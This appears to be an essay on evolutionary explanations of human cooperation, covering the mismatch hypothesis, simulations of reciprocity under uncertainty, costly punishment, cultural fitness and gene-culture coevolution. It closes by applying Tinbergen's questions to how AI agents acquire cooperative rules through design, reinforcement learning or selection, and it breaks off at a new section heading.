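Return benefits could still explain why human cooperation evolved if the laboratory is too unlike the environments in which human psychology evolved. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, call this the "big mistake" or mismatch hypothesis. According to its supporters, our ancestors lived in small, close-knit groups of relatives and lasting partners, where no encounter was truly anonymous or certain to be the last. People inclined to help would usually have been repaid or have benefited their kin. On this view, players in modern experiments still have this inclination, much as people still crave the sugar and fat that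 used to be scarce.

Price similarly argues against treating generosity in games as evidence of group selection. Behaviour that seems to harm the individual in a game may not have done so in the past, because ancestral humans did not cooperate in anything resembling an experimental game.

Critics of the mismatch hypothesis, including Fehr and Henrich, doubt that our ancestors never met strangers, since hunter-gatherers probably encountered outsiders while trading or feuding. They also point out that people can tell when helping is likely to benefit them. Raihani and Bshary cite studies in which people cooperated more in public than anonymously, and less when an interaction would not be repeated or would end soon. Even fish seem to adjust how much they cooperate based on the chance of meeting again.

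The first objection is a serious problem for any version that assumes strangers were absent. The second is weaker because it shows that people respond to the chance of a return, but not that they respond perfectly. Price notes that players give less when experimenters rule out repayment and reputation, yet still give more than a person interested only in money would. We would expect this partial adjustment from a mechanism that uses imperfect cues. But calling the remaining generosity a mistake doesn't explain why people err by being too generous rather than too suspicious of strangers.

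### Uncertainty about meeting again

Return benefits could also explain generosity towards strangers even if our ancestors did meet them, because people rarely know whether they will meet a stranger again. Refusing to help someone who would have become a lasting partner could lose years of cooperation, while helping someone who never returns wastes only one favour. Selection may therefore have favoured people who help strangers too often.

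Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) tested this reasoning with computer simulations in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*. In each generation, 500 agents formed random pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting always yields a higher payoff within a round but mutual cooperation yields more than mutual defection. Some pairs played a single round and others played several. Agents that chose to cooperate played tit-for-tat, while agents that chose to defect did so in every round. Agents reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, and the simulations ran for 10,000 generations.

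Each agent could judge only from a number whether its game was one-off or repeated. The number stood for all the clues a person might have, such as being far from home or hearing a familiar accent. Repeated games tended to have higher numbers than one-off games, but the two ranges overlapped, so an agent could mistakenly cooperate in a one-off game or defect in a repeated one. It could make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other.

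A short calculation shows why the errors differ in cost. Let *q* be the probability that the game is repeated and *T* the average number of rounds if it is, and suppose that the partner will start by cooperating. Cooperating in the first round costs *c* in either kind of game. If the game is repeated, it also secures *T* − 1 further rounds of mutual cooperation, each worth *b* − *c*. Cooperating therefore pays on average if

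*q*(*T* − 1)(*b* − *c*) > *c*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, as in the earlier examples, and an average of ten rounds, the condition becomes 18*q* > 1. Cooperating is then the better choice if the chance of a repeated game is above about 5.6%, so an agent can do better by cooperating even when it correctly believes that a game is probably one-off.

In one set of simulations, the agents formed the most accurate beliefs their clues allowed. Selection could change how often they cooperated after concluding that a game was probably one-off. This rate began near zero, where it should stay according to standard theory. The table shows the results when half of all games were one-off and the benefit was three times the cost. The break-even chances come from the formula above.

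| Chance that a game judged one-off was really repeated | Average rounds in a repeated game | Break-even chance | How often agents evolved to cooperate in games they judged one-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 | 12.5% | 87% |
| 16% | 10 | 5.6% | 96% |
| 7% | 10 | 5.6% | 47% |

In another set of simulations, the agents always acted on their beliefs, but selection could change how much evidence they needed before they believed that a game was one-off. They evolved to need very strong evidence. With the same benefits, they cooperated in about 60% of the games that really were one-off and defected in only 1% of those that were repeated. Agents also evolved to cooperate in one-off games when Delton and colleagues added accidental defections and replaced tit-for-tat with a strategy that permanently stops cooperating after a partner defects once.

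The simulations included no kinship, reputation or competition between groups. In the first set, agents cooperated while believing they would probably get nothing back, even though selection favoured their cooperation only because of return benefits.

It is unclear whether the result extends to players told by an experimenter that they will never meet again. Agents in the first set could not distinguish a game that was probably one-off from one that was almost certainly one-off, because a single inherited probability governed their behavior in both. Agents in the second set could, and they defected when the evidence that a game was one-off was strong enough. An experimenter's announcement seems to be very strong evidence. Delton and colleagues suggest that players may weigh it against other clues, such as signs that the other players belong to their own community. That seems plausible for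 students in the same university laboratory, but it is a claim about human psychology that the simulations can't confirm.

### Strategies the simulation left out

Luke McNally and Colby Tanner objected that the simulation lacked hesitant and forgiving strategies. A hesitant player defects at first but may cooperate if the relationship continues, while a forgiving player returns to cooperation once its partner stops defecting. Among such players, a selfish first move need not ruin a long relationship, so mistaking that relationship for a one-off encounter does less harm. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) accepted that this might weaken selection for generosity but insisted that it would not reverse it.

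Matthew Zefferman made a stronger criticism in 2014. He ran four sets of simulations and concluded that return benefits under uncertainty don't explain one-off cooperation, and that cultural selection is necessary. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains*, replied that two of the four sets reproduced their own result. One-off cooperation did not evolve in the other two, which contained a more complex mix of strategies. But in those two it was best to open with defection even in a relationship that was certain to last, so an agent lost nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a one-off encounter and had no reason to err towards generosity. In Delton and Krasnow's original simulations, one-off cooperation had also failed to evolve wherever cooperation in repeated games failed to evolve.

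Delton and Krasnow say that they assumed people had already evolved to reciprocate and asked what uncertainty would add. This answers Zefferman's charge that his results contradict the model, but it also shows how much the model assumes. If selection favours starting a lasting relationship with cooperation, generosity in apparently one-off encounters can follow as a by-product. Zefferman's results show that selection need not favour starting this way, which makes the earlier assurance to McNally and Tanner look too confident. Whether it did in human evolution depends on which strategies our ancestors met, which neither side's simulations can determine.

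### Does anyone punish like this outside the laboratory?

In 2012, the philosopher Francesco Guala raised a different worry. He accepted that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments but doubted that it does so in the field. He distinguished a narrow reading of the experiments, on which they show only what people are disposed to do under certain conditions, from a wide reading, on which they also show how people sustain cooperation in everyday life. Guala found little support for the wide reading in studies of small-scale societies or in the history of communities that manage shared resources. Such communities mostly rely on sanctions that burden the punisher little and on arrangements that bring the same people together repeatedly.

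In *Proximate and ultimate causes of punishment and strong reciprocity*, Barclay (2012) replied that Guala had confused proximate and ultimate causes, a mistake found in much of the work on strong reciprocity. He also warned against rejecting wide readings too quickly.

Suppose a villager ridicules a neighbour who shirks communal work. She may feel the same anger as a player who spends a unit to punish a stranger, but ridicule involves little effort or risk, and the neighbour will still be there next season, so she may well benefit if he starts to work. Guala's evidence is therefore useful for the ultimate question. If most punishment in the past involved little effort or risk and was aimed at people the punisher would meet again, it could have evolved through direct benefits. The evidence doesn't show that the anger in Fehr and Gächter's laboratory was unreal or that it has no effect elsewhere.

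Costly punishment is rare in the field, but this rarity is also hard to interpret. People may seldom bother to punish, or the threat may work so well that few people cheat. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know what happens when someone cheats and easily imposed sanctions fail.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A generous act in a one-off game is compatible with several evolutionary histories, so researchers have to look at what makes people more or less generous. Raihani and Bshary list several ways in which helping strangers could have benefited the helper, each of which suggests a different cue that people should respond to.

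| Ultimate hypothesis | How helping a stranger could have paid | What should increase helping |
|---|---|---|
| Return benefits under uncertainty | The stranger might turn out to be a lasting partner | Signs of meeting again |
| Reputation | Other people might reward the helper | Signs of being observed |
| Partner choice | Helping might reveal who would make a good partner | A chance to choose partners later |
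| Competition between groups | The helper's group might do better against others | Signs that the stranger belongs to the same group |

The studies against the mismatch hypothesis found that people respond to repetition and observation. This makes it likely that return benefits and reputation helped shape human cooperation, but it doesn't explain the generosity that remains in anonymous one-off games.

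Studies of punishment are a little more specific. Krasnow and Delton report that people are more likely to punish when they believe the offender would otherwise harm them or people they value, when punishing would earn them a reputation for defending their interests, and when they intend to cooperate with the offender later. People who are physically strong or well connected are also more willing to use aggression to get their way.

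The finding that people punish more when they expect to deal with the offender again is more informative than the finding that strong people punish more readily. Strong people lose less by punishing, so selection could have made them readier to punish whether the benefits went to the punisher or to the group. But if punishment had evolved only because it helped the group, it should matter less whether the punisher expects to deal with the offender again.

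An explanation based on direct benefits must still account for why anyone in a group punishes instead of leaving it to others. Krasnow and Delton describe a model in which selection could adjust how willing each individual was to punish, whereas earlier models had divided individuals into punishers and non-punishers. Selection produced some willingness to punish in groups of up to 25, the largest they tried, even though groups could not compete with each other. For this to happen, punished individuals had to cooperate afterwards and the punisher had to live long enough to benefit. Fehr and Gächter's players could not benefit in this way, but a disposition that evolved under such conditions might still have made them punish.

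Group membership is harder to use as evidence because people who expect to meet members of their own group again should treat them well whether return benefits or competition between groups shaped cooperation. Raihani and Bshary note that competition between groups also doesn't readily explain help for anonymous players in a laboratory, since it predicts help for members of one's own group and an anonymous player could just as easily be an outsider.

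Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, tried to get past this overlap by modelling both processes in detail. Efferson and Jarid Zimmermann had already criticised the argument from uncertainty in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*. In the game used in the 2024 models, one player can transfer any part of an endowment to another, who can then transfer something back, and the experimenters double every transfer. Strategies could therefore differ in how much a player gives at first and how the player responds to larger or smaller gifts.

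The simulations covered repeated interactions without group competition, group competition without repeated interactions, and both together. Repeated interactions alone sustained cooperation only when strategies were very simple. With more flexible strategies, mutations could produce "ambiguous" reciprocators, which give more than they received from a stingy partner but less than they received from a generous one. Once everyone was generous, it hardly mattered how a player would respond to stinginess, so those responses drifted at random. Ambiguous reciprocators then spread in some of the resulting populations and gave way to players who steadily reduced their gifts. Raising the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

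Group competition alone did not reliably sustain cooperation either, largely because the groups soon became too similar for selection between them to have much effect. When the two processes operated together, competition between groups limited ambiguous reciprocity. Players often evolved to reciprocate generously within their group and ungenerously outside it.

The three histories therefore led to different predictions for a one-off game. If cooperation evolved through repeated interactions alone, people should begin with small gifts and return less than they receive, even within their own group. If it evolved through both processes together, they should cooperate with insiders but not with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues had people in Papua New Guinea play the game once with a partner from their own group or from another, and the results matched the prediction for both processes together.

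This is a better test than asking whether people are generous in one-off games, because the hypotheses predict different patterns of giving. It also directly challenges Delton and colleagues, whose agents could only play tit-for-tat or defect, so ambiguous reciprocity could never arise among them. But the inference depends on how accurate the models are. Efferson and colleagues acknowledge that we know little about how often people moved between ancestral groups, so they tried many combinations of conditions. Their result is also hard to reconcile with reciprocity in animals such as rats and starlings, unless group competition or kin selection stabilises it in those species. The experiment can't show whether the participants inherited their way of treating insiders and outsiders or learned it from the people around them.

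## Do culture and feedback break down the distinction?

The players in Papua New Guinea who treated insiders generously may have learned to do so from their parents and neighbours. If so, it is hard to say whether the learning belongs in the proximate or the ultimate explanation of their generosity. Cultural transmission, which passes on behaviour through teaching, imitation and other social learning, happens within a person's lifetime, as hormonal changes do, but it also carries behaviour from one generation to the next, as genes do.

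Feedback raises a similar difficulty, because animals and people can change their surroundings, including the other animals and people in them, and so change which of their descendants leave the most offspring. Some biologists and philosophers have concluded that culture and feedback make the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes untenable, or at least that Mayr drew the line in the wrong place.

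### Is culture a proximate cause?

Scott-Phillips and colleagues think that researchers often confuse the two kinds of explanation when they study culture, as they do with cooperation. They regard cultural transmission as a proximate mechanism. Suppose a girl shares meat with her neighbours because her parents taught her to. The teaching helps trigger the sharing, much as a begging call triggers feeding in a bird. The teaching doesn't explain why humans have minds that absorb such lessons, or why acting on them raised anyone's inclusive fitness.

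They make the same argument about language. Some researchers explain word order by cultural evolution. Laland and colleagues cite a comparison of language family trees which found that a language's word order depends mainly on its earlier state. Scott-Phillips and colleagues reply that an ultimate explanation would have to account for why producing sentences with a given word order does or doesn't bring inclusive fitness benefits.

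This argument works best if genes largely determine what people can learn. Laland and colleagues note that evolutionary psychologists often compare culture to the buttons on a jukebox. For example, people might be born with one programme for sharing in lean times and another for times of plenty, and their neighbours' behaviour would only determine which one they use. Natural selection would have produced both programmes, so it would provide the ultimate explanation.

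The argument works less well for cars. Natural selection produced the hands and brains that build them, but biological fitness explains almost nothing about a car's design. Technologies such as the electric motor came from long series of small improvements, which accumulated for reasons other than the improvers having more children. In *More on how and why* (2012), Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues therefore argue that culture is best treated as a proximate mechanism if genes specify most of what people learn, but that cultural evolution provides a second class of ultimate explanation if genes leave the content largely open.

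### Cultural fitness

Culture can supply ultimate explanations only if something in it plays the role that fitness plays in genetic evolution. El Mouden, André and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, set out to define fitness, relatedness and altruism for culture. A trait's cultural fitness is its overall influence on the traits of the next cultural generation, meaning the people who learn from the current one. A childless teacher whose pupils all adopt her habits has high cultural fitness but no direct genetic fitness.

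A simple model of imitation shows how the two can differ. Suppose half the adults in a village share grain and half don't. Each young person observes two adults at random. If both behave alike, the young person copies them. If they differ, the young person copies whichever is more prosperous, and this is the sharer 60% of the time, perhaps because people help sharers after a bad harvest. A quarter of the young people see two sharers and half see one of each, so the proportion who share in the next generation is

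0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55.

The average sharer has 1.1 learners and the average non-sharer 0.9. These numbers are their cultural fitnesses, and they don't depend on how many children anyone has. If sharers raise two children each and non-sharers three, sharing still spreads, because the young learn from any adult in the village. If they learned only from their parents, the proportion of sharers would fall to 2/5.

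Cultural and genetic fitness can also be correlated. People tend to imitate prestigious people, and if those people also have more surviving children, learning will favour much the same behaviour as genetic selection would. El Mouden and colleagues suggest that genetic evolution may have shaped this preference for prestigious models. But prestige can also reinforce itself, as in what the anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls the "Paris Hilton effect", where someone becomes more and more famous only because they are already famous.

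The difference matters for models of strong reciprocity. In the model that Boyd, Gintis and two colleagues published in 2003, individuals acquire their behaviour by imitation, so the model shows how punishment could gain cultural fitness. It would show that punishers left more offspring only if the people whom others imitated also had more children. The model therefore need not answer a critic who asks how punishing raised direct fitness. The question is still fair, because if imitation regularly led people into behaviour that left them with fewer children, selection should have favoured people who were choosier about what they copied.

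Another difficulty is that learners often change what they learn. El Mouden and colleagues build their framework on the Price equation, which divides any change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to transmission:

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

Here *z* is an individual's trait, *w* is its fitness and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if individuals with more of the trait have higher fitness. The last term is the average change in the trait between an individual and those who inherit or learn from that individual, weighted by fitness.

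In the village, let *z* be 1 for a sharer and 0 for anyone else. Average cultural fitness is 1 and the covariance is 0.05, which accounts for the whole rise from 50% to 55%. If one in ten of the young people who copy a sharer misunderstand the custom and do not share, the last term becomes −0.1 × 0.55 = −0.055. The proportion of sharers then falls from 50% to 49.5%, even though cultural selection favours sharing.

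Genetic copying errors are relatively rare, but the anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that cultural transmission is full of systematic changes. People can't observe the meaning of a word or the point of a custom, so they infer it, and their existing psychology biases their inferences towards certain "attractors". Boyd, Henrich and their colleague Peter Richerson accept most of this but still consider cultural change Darwinian. According to Vromen's *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, Henrich and Boyd have shown that strong attractors might even speed up the processes that standard models of selection describe.

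Sperber's point still weakens the inference from apparent design to cultural selection. In laboratory studies where learners pass an artificial language from one to the next, the language becomes more regular. Learners might be choosing the more regular versions, or each might be making the language a little more regular without noticing. If learners are changing the language in this way, and the tendency to do so is innate, then the genetic evolution of their minds is part of the ultimate explanation.

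In *Hanging On To The Edges*, Nettle (2017) considers the real problem for a unified Darwinian theory of culture to be that cultural cases vary so much in how closely they resemble genetic evolution. A technique that apprentices copy exactly for generations resembles a gene fairly closely, while a half-remembered proverb hardly does. It therefore seems unlikely that all of culture belongs on one side of the proximate/ultimate distinction.

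### How norms could change genes

Culture can also alter human genetic evolution, and dairy farming is a standard example. Once people keep animals for milk, adults who can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, get more from their food than adults who can't. Genes for digesting lactose then spread, which makes dairy farming more worthwhile. Biologists call this feedback gene-culture coevolution.

Vromen describes how the same process might have shaped cooperation. Genetic evolution first gave humans the ability to learn from one another on a large scale. Norms, such as one requiring hunters to share their meat, then spread by cultural transmission. People began to shun anyone who broke the norms, refusing to share food or mate with them. Those who were bad at learning norms therefore had fewer children, and genes that made norms easier to learn and internalise became more common. Some researchers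 call the result a "norm psychology". People with it can presumably keep up more demanding norms, which would strengthen the selection further.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the norms matter. Suppose that being shunned reduces a person's offspring by two, and that careless learners have a 25% chance of being shunned and careful learners a 5% chance. Their average losses are then 0.5 and 0.1 offspring. If careful learning itself reduces offspring by 0.2, through lost time or missed opportunities, careful learners still have 0.2 more offspring on average than careless ones. In a group without the norms, they would have 0.2 fewer, because careful learning would bring no benefit. The same gene would spread in one group and decline in the other because of a cultural difference between them.

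This is a better explanation of why people internalise norms than of why they cooperate. Selection would favour learning the local norm just as strongly if it demanded revenge on the neighbouring village. Another explanation is needed for why so many norms require people to help one another, and competition between groups is one candidate. The shunning may be easier to explain than costly punishment, because a family that refuses to feed an offender keeps the food, much as a legume saves resources by withholding them from an unproductive nodule.

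Norms might also help strong reciprocity to evolve by making people's reproductive success more equal. If a custom of sharing food means that a strong reciprocator has one fewer offspring than a selfish neighbour instead of two, competition between groups has to offset only half the disadvantage. Several models by advocates of strong reciprocity assume that such "levelling" customs evolved first. Vromen notes that other biologists dispute whether cultural evolution creates conditions that favour strong reciprocity.

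Henrich argues that cultural evolution has been the central force in human genetic evolution for hundreds of thousands of years. Laland and colleagues' most concrete examples come from diet and disease. Farming and cooking favoured genes for digesting new foods, and practices that created breeding sites for mosquitoes favoured genes for resisting malaria. These cases are strong evidence that culture can redirect genetic selection. They support the account of norms only indirectly, because researchers can identify a gene for digesting lactose much more easily than one for taking norms seriously.

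### The peacock's tail

Laland and colleagues think Mayr's warbler example has given biologists a misleading picture of evolution. Winter comes to New Hampshire whether or not warblers migrate, so causation seems to run in one direction, from the environment to the bird. They contrast this with the peacock's tail, which evolved because peahens prefer males with certain tails. The preference evolved in turn because differences between males' tails were associated with differences in fitness. Each trait contributes to selection on the other, which Laland and colleagues call reciprocal causation.

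A peahen's choice of mate depends on her experience as she grows up as well as on her genes. How she chooses is a proximate matter, yet it is part of the ultimate explanation of the peacock's tail. Organisms can also affect selection by changing their physical environment, which biologists call niche construction. Earthworms, for example, change the structure and chemistry of the soil, which changes the selection on the organs that control their water balance.

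Laland and colleagues apply the same reasoning to human cooperation. Teaching, imitation and punishment affect who does well in a group and therefore which dispositions selection favours. On this view, advocates of strong reciprocity who include punishment in their account of why cooperation evolved may be describing feedback rather than confusing proximate and ultimate explanations. West and his co-authors insist that a selection pressure must exist before the mechanism it selects. Laland and colleagues reply that norm-based preferences, which may build on much older predispositions, can create new selection pressures once they exist.

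Laland and colleagues divide Mayr's position into two claims. They accept the first, that proximate and ultimate explanations are not rivals, and write that proximate explanations "cannot replace, or render unnecessary, ultimate explanations". An overview by supporters of niche-construction theory, *The evolutionary significance of proximate causes*, likewise calls Mayr's point valid and uncontroversial. Laland and colleagues reject only the second claim, that ultimate explanations may not mention development or other proximate processes.

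Much of the paradox disappears once we specify whose behaviour we are explaining. A peahen's nervous system is part of the explanation of how she chooses a mate, and also of why males evolved long tails. It doesn't explain why peahens evolved their preference, which depends on how peahens with other preferences fared. The same reasoning applies to client fish, whose aggression deters cleaner wrasse from cheating. "Proximate" therefore describes a mechanism's role in explaining a particular behaviour, and the same mechanism can have a different role in explaining the behaviour of another individual, including the animal's own descendants.

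### Do the causes take turns?

Dickins and Barton (2013), in *Reciprocal causation and the proximate–ultimate distinction*, reply that Laland and colleagues rely on the distinction they attack, and that existing theory accounts for their examples. The first point seems right, because saying that how a peahen chooses a mate helps explain why the peacock's tail evolved requires separating the two questions.

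Dickins and Barton also object to the word "reciprocal". As Vromen reports their argument, the word implies that traits and environments affect each other simultaneously, whereas they do so in turn. Genes made extensive social learning possible, social learning produced norms, and norms then changed the selection on genes. Each step runs in one direction, although the sequence starts and ends with genes.

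A toy model of the peafowl makes the difference look small. Let *t* be the average length of the tail, measured from its starting value, and *p* the average strength of the preference. In each generation the preference lengthens the tail, and the tail strengthens the preference:

*t*(next) = *t* + 0.1*p*

*p*(next) = *p* + 0.1*t*.

If *t* starts at 0 and *p* at 1, the tail grows to 0.1 in the next generation while the preference stays at 1, and one generation later the tail reaches 0.2 and the preference 1.01. Dickins and Barton could rightly point out that every new value depends only on earlier ones, and Laland and colleagues could rightly reply that neither equation can be solved without the other. They would still predict the same tails.

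A further reply, which Vromen attributes to West's side of the argument, separates evolutionary processes from the conditions that alter them. In standard theory, four processes change the frequencies of genes: natural selection, mutation, migration between populations, and genetic drift, which is change by chance. Norms and earthworm burrows change the conditions in which these processes operate but are not evolutionary processes themselves, so an ultimate explanation can take them as given. For example, it could be that careful learners had more children in groups that shunned people who broke norms, with no account of how the norms arose.

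Vromen accepts that an explanation may start there but sees no reason why it must. If culture created the conditions that mattered most, leaving it out gives the false impression that natural selection did most of the explanatory work. That depends, I would say, on the comparison behind the question~

Natural selection acted on both humans and chimpanzees, so an explanation of why humans have a norm psychology and chimpanzees don't has to include what differed between them. On this theory, that was the presence of norms. An explanation of why careful learners became more common within a group that already had norms can take those norms as given.

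A limit like this is necessary because every cause has earlier causes. The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology* makes a similar point against the historian of biology Ron Amundson, who argued that understanding evolution requires understanding development. If evolutionary theory had to include everything that operates continuously in organisms and that selection changes, it would also have to include biochemistry and physiology. Culture or development belongs in an ultimate explanation if it made a difference to what evolved.

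### What does "ultimate" mean?

The word "ultimate" causes problems even without culture or feedback. In *Proximate and ultimate causes*, Haig (2013) argues that biologists use "proximate" and "ultimate" for two different distinctions. Mayr emphasised the distinction between immediate and historical causes, whereas many evolutionary biologists now mean the distinction between a trait's mechanism and its adaptive function. Haig recommends abandoning the term "ultimate cause" because it is ambiguous.

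A behavior's evolutionary history can differ from its present function. Suppose that helping at the nest first spread in a bird species because the helpers were feeding siblings. Later, unrelated immigrants joined the groups, and now selection maintains the helping mainly because helpers receive help in return. Kin selection explains why the helping first spread, and return benefits explain its present function. Two biologists looking for "the ultimate explanation" could therefore give different answers and both be right.

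Andy Gardner, one of West's co-authors, defended the functional reading in 2013, arguing that an ultimate explanation gives a trait's adaptive rationale, roughly what it is for. He based this on a mathematical link between selection and function, according to which natural selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness. Genetic drift can't supply an ultimate explanation in this sense. If a tendency to help became universal on a small island by chance, it would have an evolutionary history but no adaptive rationale. But Laland and colleagues allow drift as part of an ultimate explanation.

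Gardner's reading suits research on cooperation, where the puzzle is usually how helping could benefit the helper's genes. It is less suitable for asking where a trait came from. Gardner also worried that reciprocal causation would leave biologists unable to separate causes from one another. This seems exaggerated, since the theory of sexual selection has long covered traits that drive each other's evolution.

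The philosopher Brett Calcott thinks the distinction is a false dichotomy, and his *Why the Proximate-Ultimate Distinction Is Misleading, and Why It Matters* (2013) applies this criticism to the evolution of cooperation. Brown's *Proximate Versus Ultimate Causation and Evo-Devo* (2020) explains what Calcott thinks the distinction leaves out. Mayr paired mechanisms with individuals and history with populations, but biologists can also describe how a mechanism changed, step by step, over evolutionary time. Calcott calls such accounts lineage explanations. A lineage explanation of the horse's hoof would list the small changes in development that led from a foot with three toes to a foot with one. It wouldn't explain how a living horse grows its hoof or why horses with smaller side toes left more young.

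De Waal's proposal that empathy began in parental care and later extended to other companions is partly an explanation of this kind. To complete it, researchers would have to show which changes in the brain allowed other individuals to trigger the response that parents have to their own young. Such an explanation fits under Tinbergen's question about evolutionary history, so Calcott's criticism counts more against the division into proximate and ultimate explanations than against Tinbergen's four questions.

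Brown also explains why biologists could ignore development for so long. They made what she calls two "bets": that small genetic changes usually produce small changes in traits, and that over long periods development supplies variation about equally in all directions. If both hold, selection determines the direction of evolution, and biologists can leave development out. Research on development has put the second bet in doubt. Laland and colleagues cite mammals' teeth, which share a system of growth that allows them to vary only in certain directions. Cooperation could be similarly constrained if some helpful dispositions are easier than others to build from existing brains.

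Vromen proposes keeping "proximate" and "ultimate" for explanations and using other words for causes and for their distance in time. The table applies his terms to a child who shares food because of a norm.

| What the old terms ran together | Vromen's terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of cause | Behaviour-generating mechanisms and evolutionary processes | The child's capacity for shame; selection against people who broke norms |
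| Parts of the causal chain | Nearby parts and remote parts | A scolding this morning; the shunning of people long ago |
| Kinds of explanation | Proximate explanations and ultimate explanations | How the child comes to share; why selection favoured a readiness to learn norms |

In these terms, shame in the child's ancestors was a behaviour-generating mechanism that acted in a remote part of the causal chain, and it belongs in an ultimate explanation of the child's psychology. In the older vocabulary, shame would be a proximate cause inside an ultimate explanation, which sounds like a mistake.

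### Facts and words

Some of these disputes are about wording and would continue even if everyone knew what had happened. Suppose both sides agree that sharing spread through the village because young people copied prosperous adults. One side calls this an ultimate explanation because it involves selection among cultural traits. The other calls it proximate because it doesn't say how copying affected anyone's inclusive fitness. They can avoid the disagreement by saying whether they mean cultural or genetic fitness. Whether feedback is "reciprocal" or a sequence is also mostly a question of wording, as is whether an explanation should begin before or after the norms appeared.

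How much genes restrict what people learn is a factual question. So is whether the people others imitated also tended to have more children, and whether shunning was common and harmful enough to change human genes. Henrich's claim about the "central force" is partly factual too, although people who agreed about everything that happened might still disagree about which cause was central.

Studying children who grow up in a society other than their parents' could help settle some of these questions. They are a rough human equivalent of the rats raised among another strain. If they treat insiders and outsiders as their adoptive neighbours do, the difference between the two societies in this behaviour is probably learned. The human ability to learn such rules might still be a result of genetic selection in groups with norms.

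Laland and colleagues recommend statistical methods that test causal hypotheses against observations. For example, suppose keeping cattle affected the frequency of the genes for digesting lactose only because it led people to drink milk. Then, among populations that drank equal amounts of milk, a longer history of keeping cattle should not predict a higher frequency of those genes. If it does, the hypothesis is missing some other connection. The same test could in principle apply to norms and cooperation, but researchers would need to know how severely past societies treated people who broke their norms, and there is far less surviving evidence of shunning than of keeping cattle.

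## What takes the place of natural selection when AI agents cooperate?

Depending on the AI agent, a programmer's plan, a history of rewards or repeated copying fills part of the role that natural selection fills in biology, and each does so differently. An AI agent is a program that acts, observes the results and adjusts what it does next. It often leaves better records of its past than a human society does, since its developers may still have its code, its training data and a log of every reward it received. If the agent helps its partners, the developers can sometimes look up how it came to do so, and natural selection may not appear in those records.

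### Tinbergen's questions for machines

*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) adapted Tinbergen's four questions to machines and kept the division into "how" and "why". The mechanism of a behaviour is what triggers and generates it, such as the simple rules early trading programs used to buy and sell. Its development is how the machine acquired it, which may be through an engineer's design choices, training data or the machine's own experience. For example, a program trained to maximise long-term profit can pick up peculiar short-term trading habits from the market's response to its earlier trades.

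Function changes more in the move from animals to machines. Instead of fitness, Rahwan and colleagues look at what a behaviour does for people, because people decide which machines become common. Profitable trading strategies spread when developers take them to a new employer or when rivals work out how they operate. Similarly, a customer-service agent that concedes every refund could become common if the shops that use it keep more customers, even if it does badly in each negotiation. History matters too, because engineers reuse old parts. For example, early decisions about microprocessors still shape modern computers.

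He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) applied the four questions to interpretability, where researchers try to explain what happens inside neural networks and mostly study mechanism. They treat evolution as the question of which market forces and other incentives shaped the dominant models, and function as the question of why developers select some features of models over others. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, started from the same framework to study agents built on language models, which are networks trained to predict text. They warn against inferring a mechanism from behaviour alone, because a reply can sound empathetic whether or not any feeling lies behind it.

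Rahwan et al. and He et al. both count training as part of development, which makes it an answer to *how* an agent comes to cooperate, like a young bird's learning. Yet "because training rewarded it" also sounds like a good answer to *why* the agent cooperates.

### One rule, three origins

An agent that plays tit-for-tat copies its partner's last move. With the payoffs from the earlier example and an even chance of meeting again, it earns 4 on average against a partner that reciprocates, while an agent that always defects earns 3.

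A programmer could write the rule that an agent copies its partner's last move. The proximate explanation for the copying is then a few lines of code that store the move and repeat it. The ultimate explanation is that the programmer expected copying to sustain cooperation, though she may be wrong and the agent may not have played a game yet. Natural selection can favour a rule only for benefits it has already produced, but a programmer can choose one for benefits she expects.

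Alternatively, the agent could learn the rule through reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens whatever tendencies lead to reward. Suppose the agent either copies or defects throughout each game, and that an adjustable number θ sets the probability *p* that it copies (through the usual logistic curve). After each game, a standard algorithm changes θ by an average of

α*p*(1 − *p*)(*R*(copy) − *R*(defect)),

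where α is the size of the learning steps and the two *R*s are the average rewards for copying and defecting. If α is 0.1, *p* is 0.5 and the rewards are 4 and 3, θ rises by 0.1 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.025 per game, and copying becomes slightly more likely. If the chance of meeting again is only 0.2, the rewards are 2.5 and 3, so θ falls and the agent learns to defect. The how answer for this agent is its learned settings. The why answer is that copying earned more reward than defecting in past games, together with the developers' reasons for rewarding what they did.

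A company might instead run many variants, some that copy and some that defect, and make new agents in proportion to what the old ones earned. If half the variants copy and all of them play against reciprocating partners, copiers earn 4 for every 3 that defectors earn, so they make up 4/(4 + 3), or 57%, of the next generation. The answer to how the agents cooperate could be the same code that the programmer wrote. The answer to why they cooperate is that copiers produced more new agents, which can happen without anyone at the company understanding the rule. This answer comes closest to an ultimate explanation in biology.

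| Origin | How the agent copies its partner | Why it has the rule | If partners had seldom met again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer wrote it | Lines of code | The programmer expected it to sustain cooperation | The agent would still copy, unless the programmer foresaw the problem |
| Training reinforced it | Learned settings | Copying earned more reward in training | Training would have taught the agent to defect |
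| Variants that follow it spread | Code or learned settings | Copiers earned more, so the company made more of them | Defectors would have spread |

An observer could not tell the three agents apart by watching them play, and inspecting their internals might not help, because an engineer could translate the trained agent's rule into code. Real agents also usually have mixed origins. Engineers design a network, training shapes it, the company releases the version that does best in tests, and competitors imitate whatever sells. Explaining why such an agent cooperates may require a separate answer for each stage.

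### How a motive survives training

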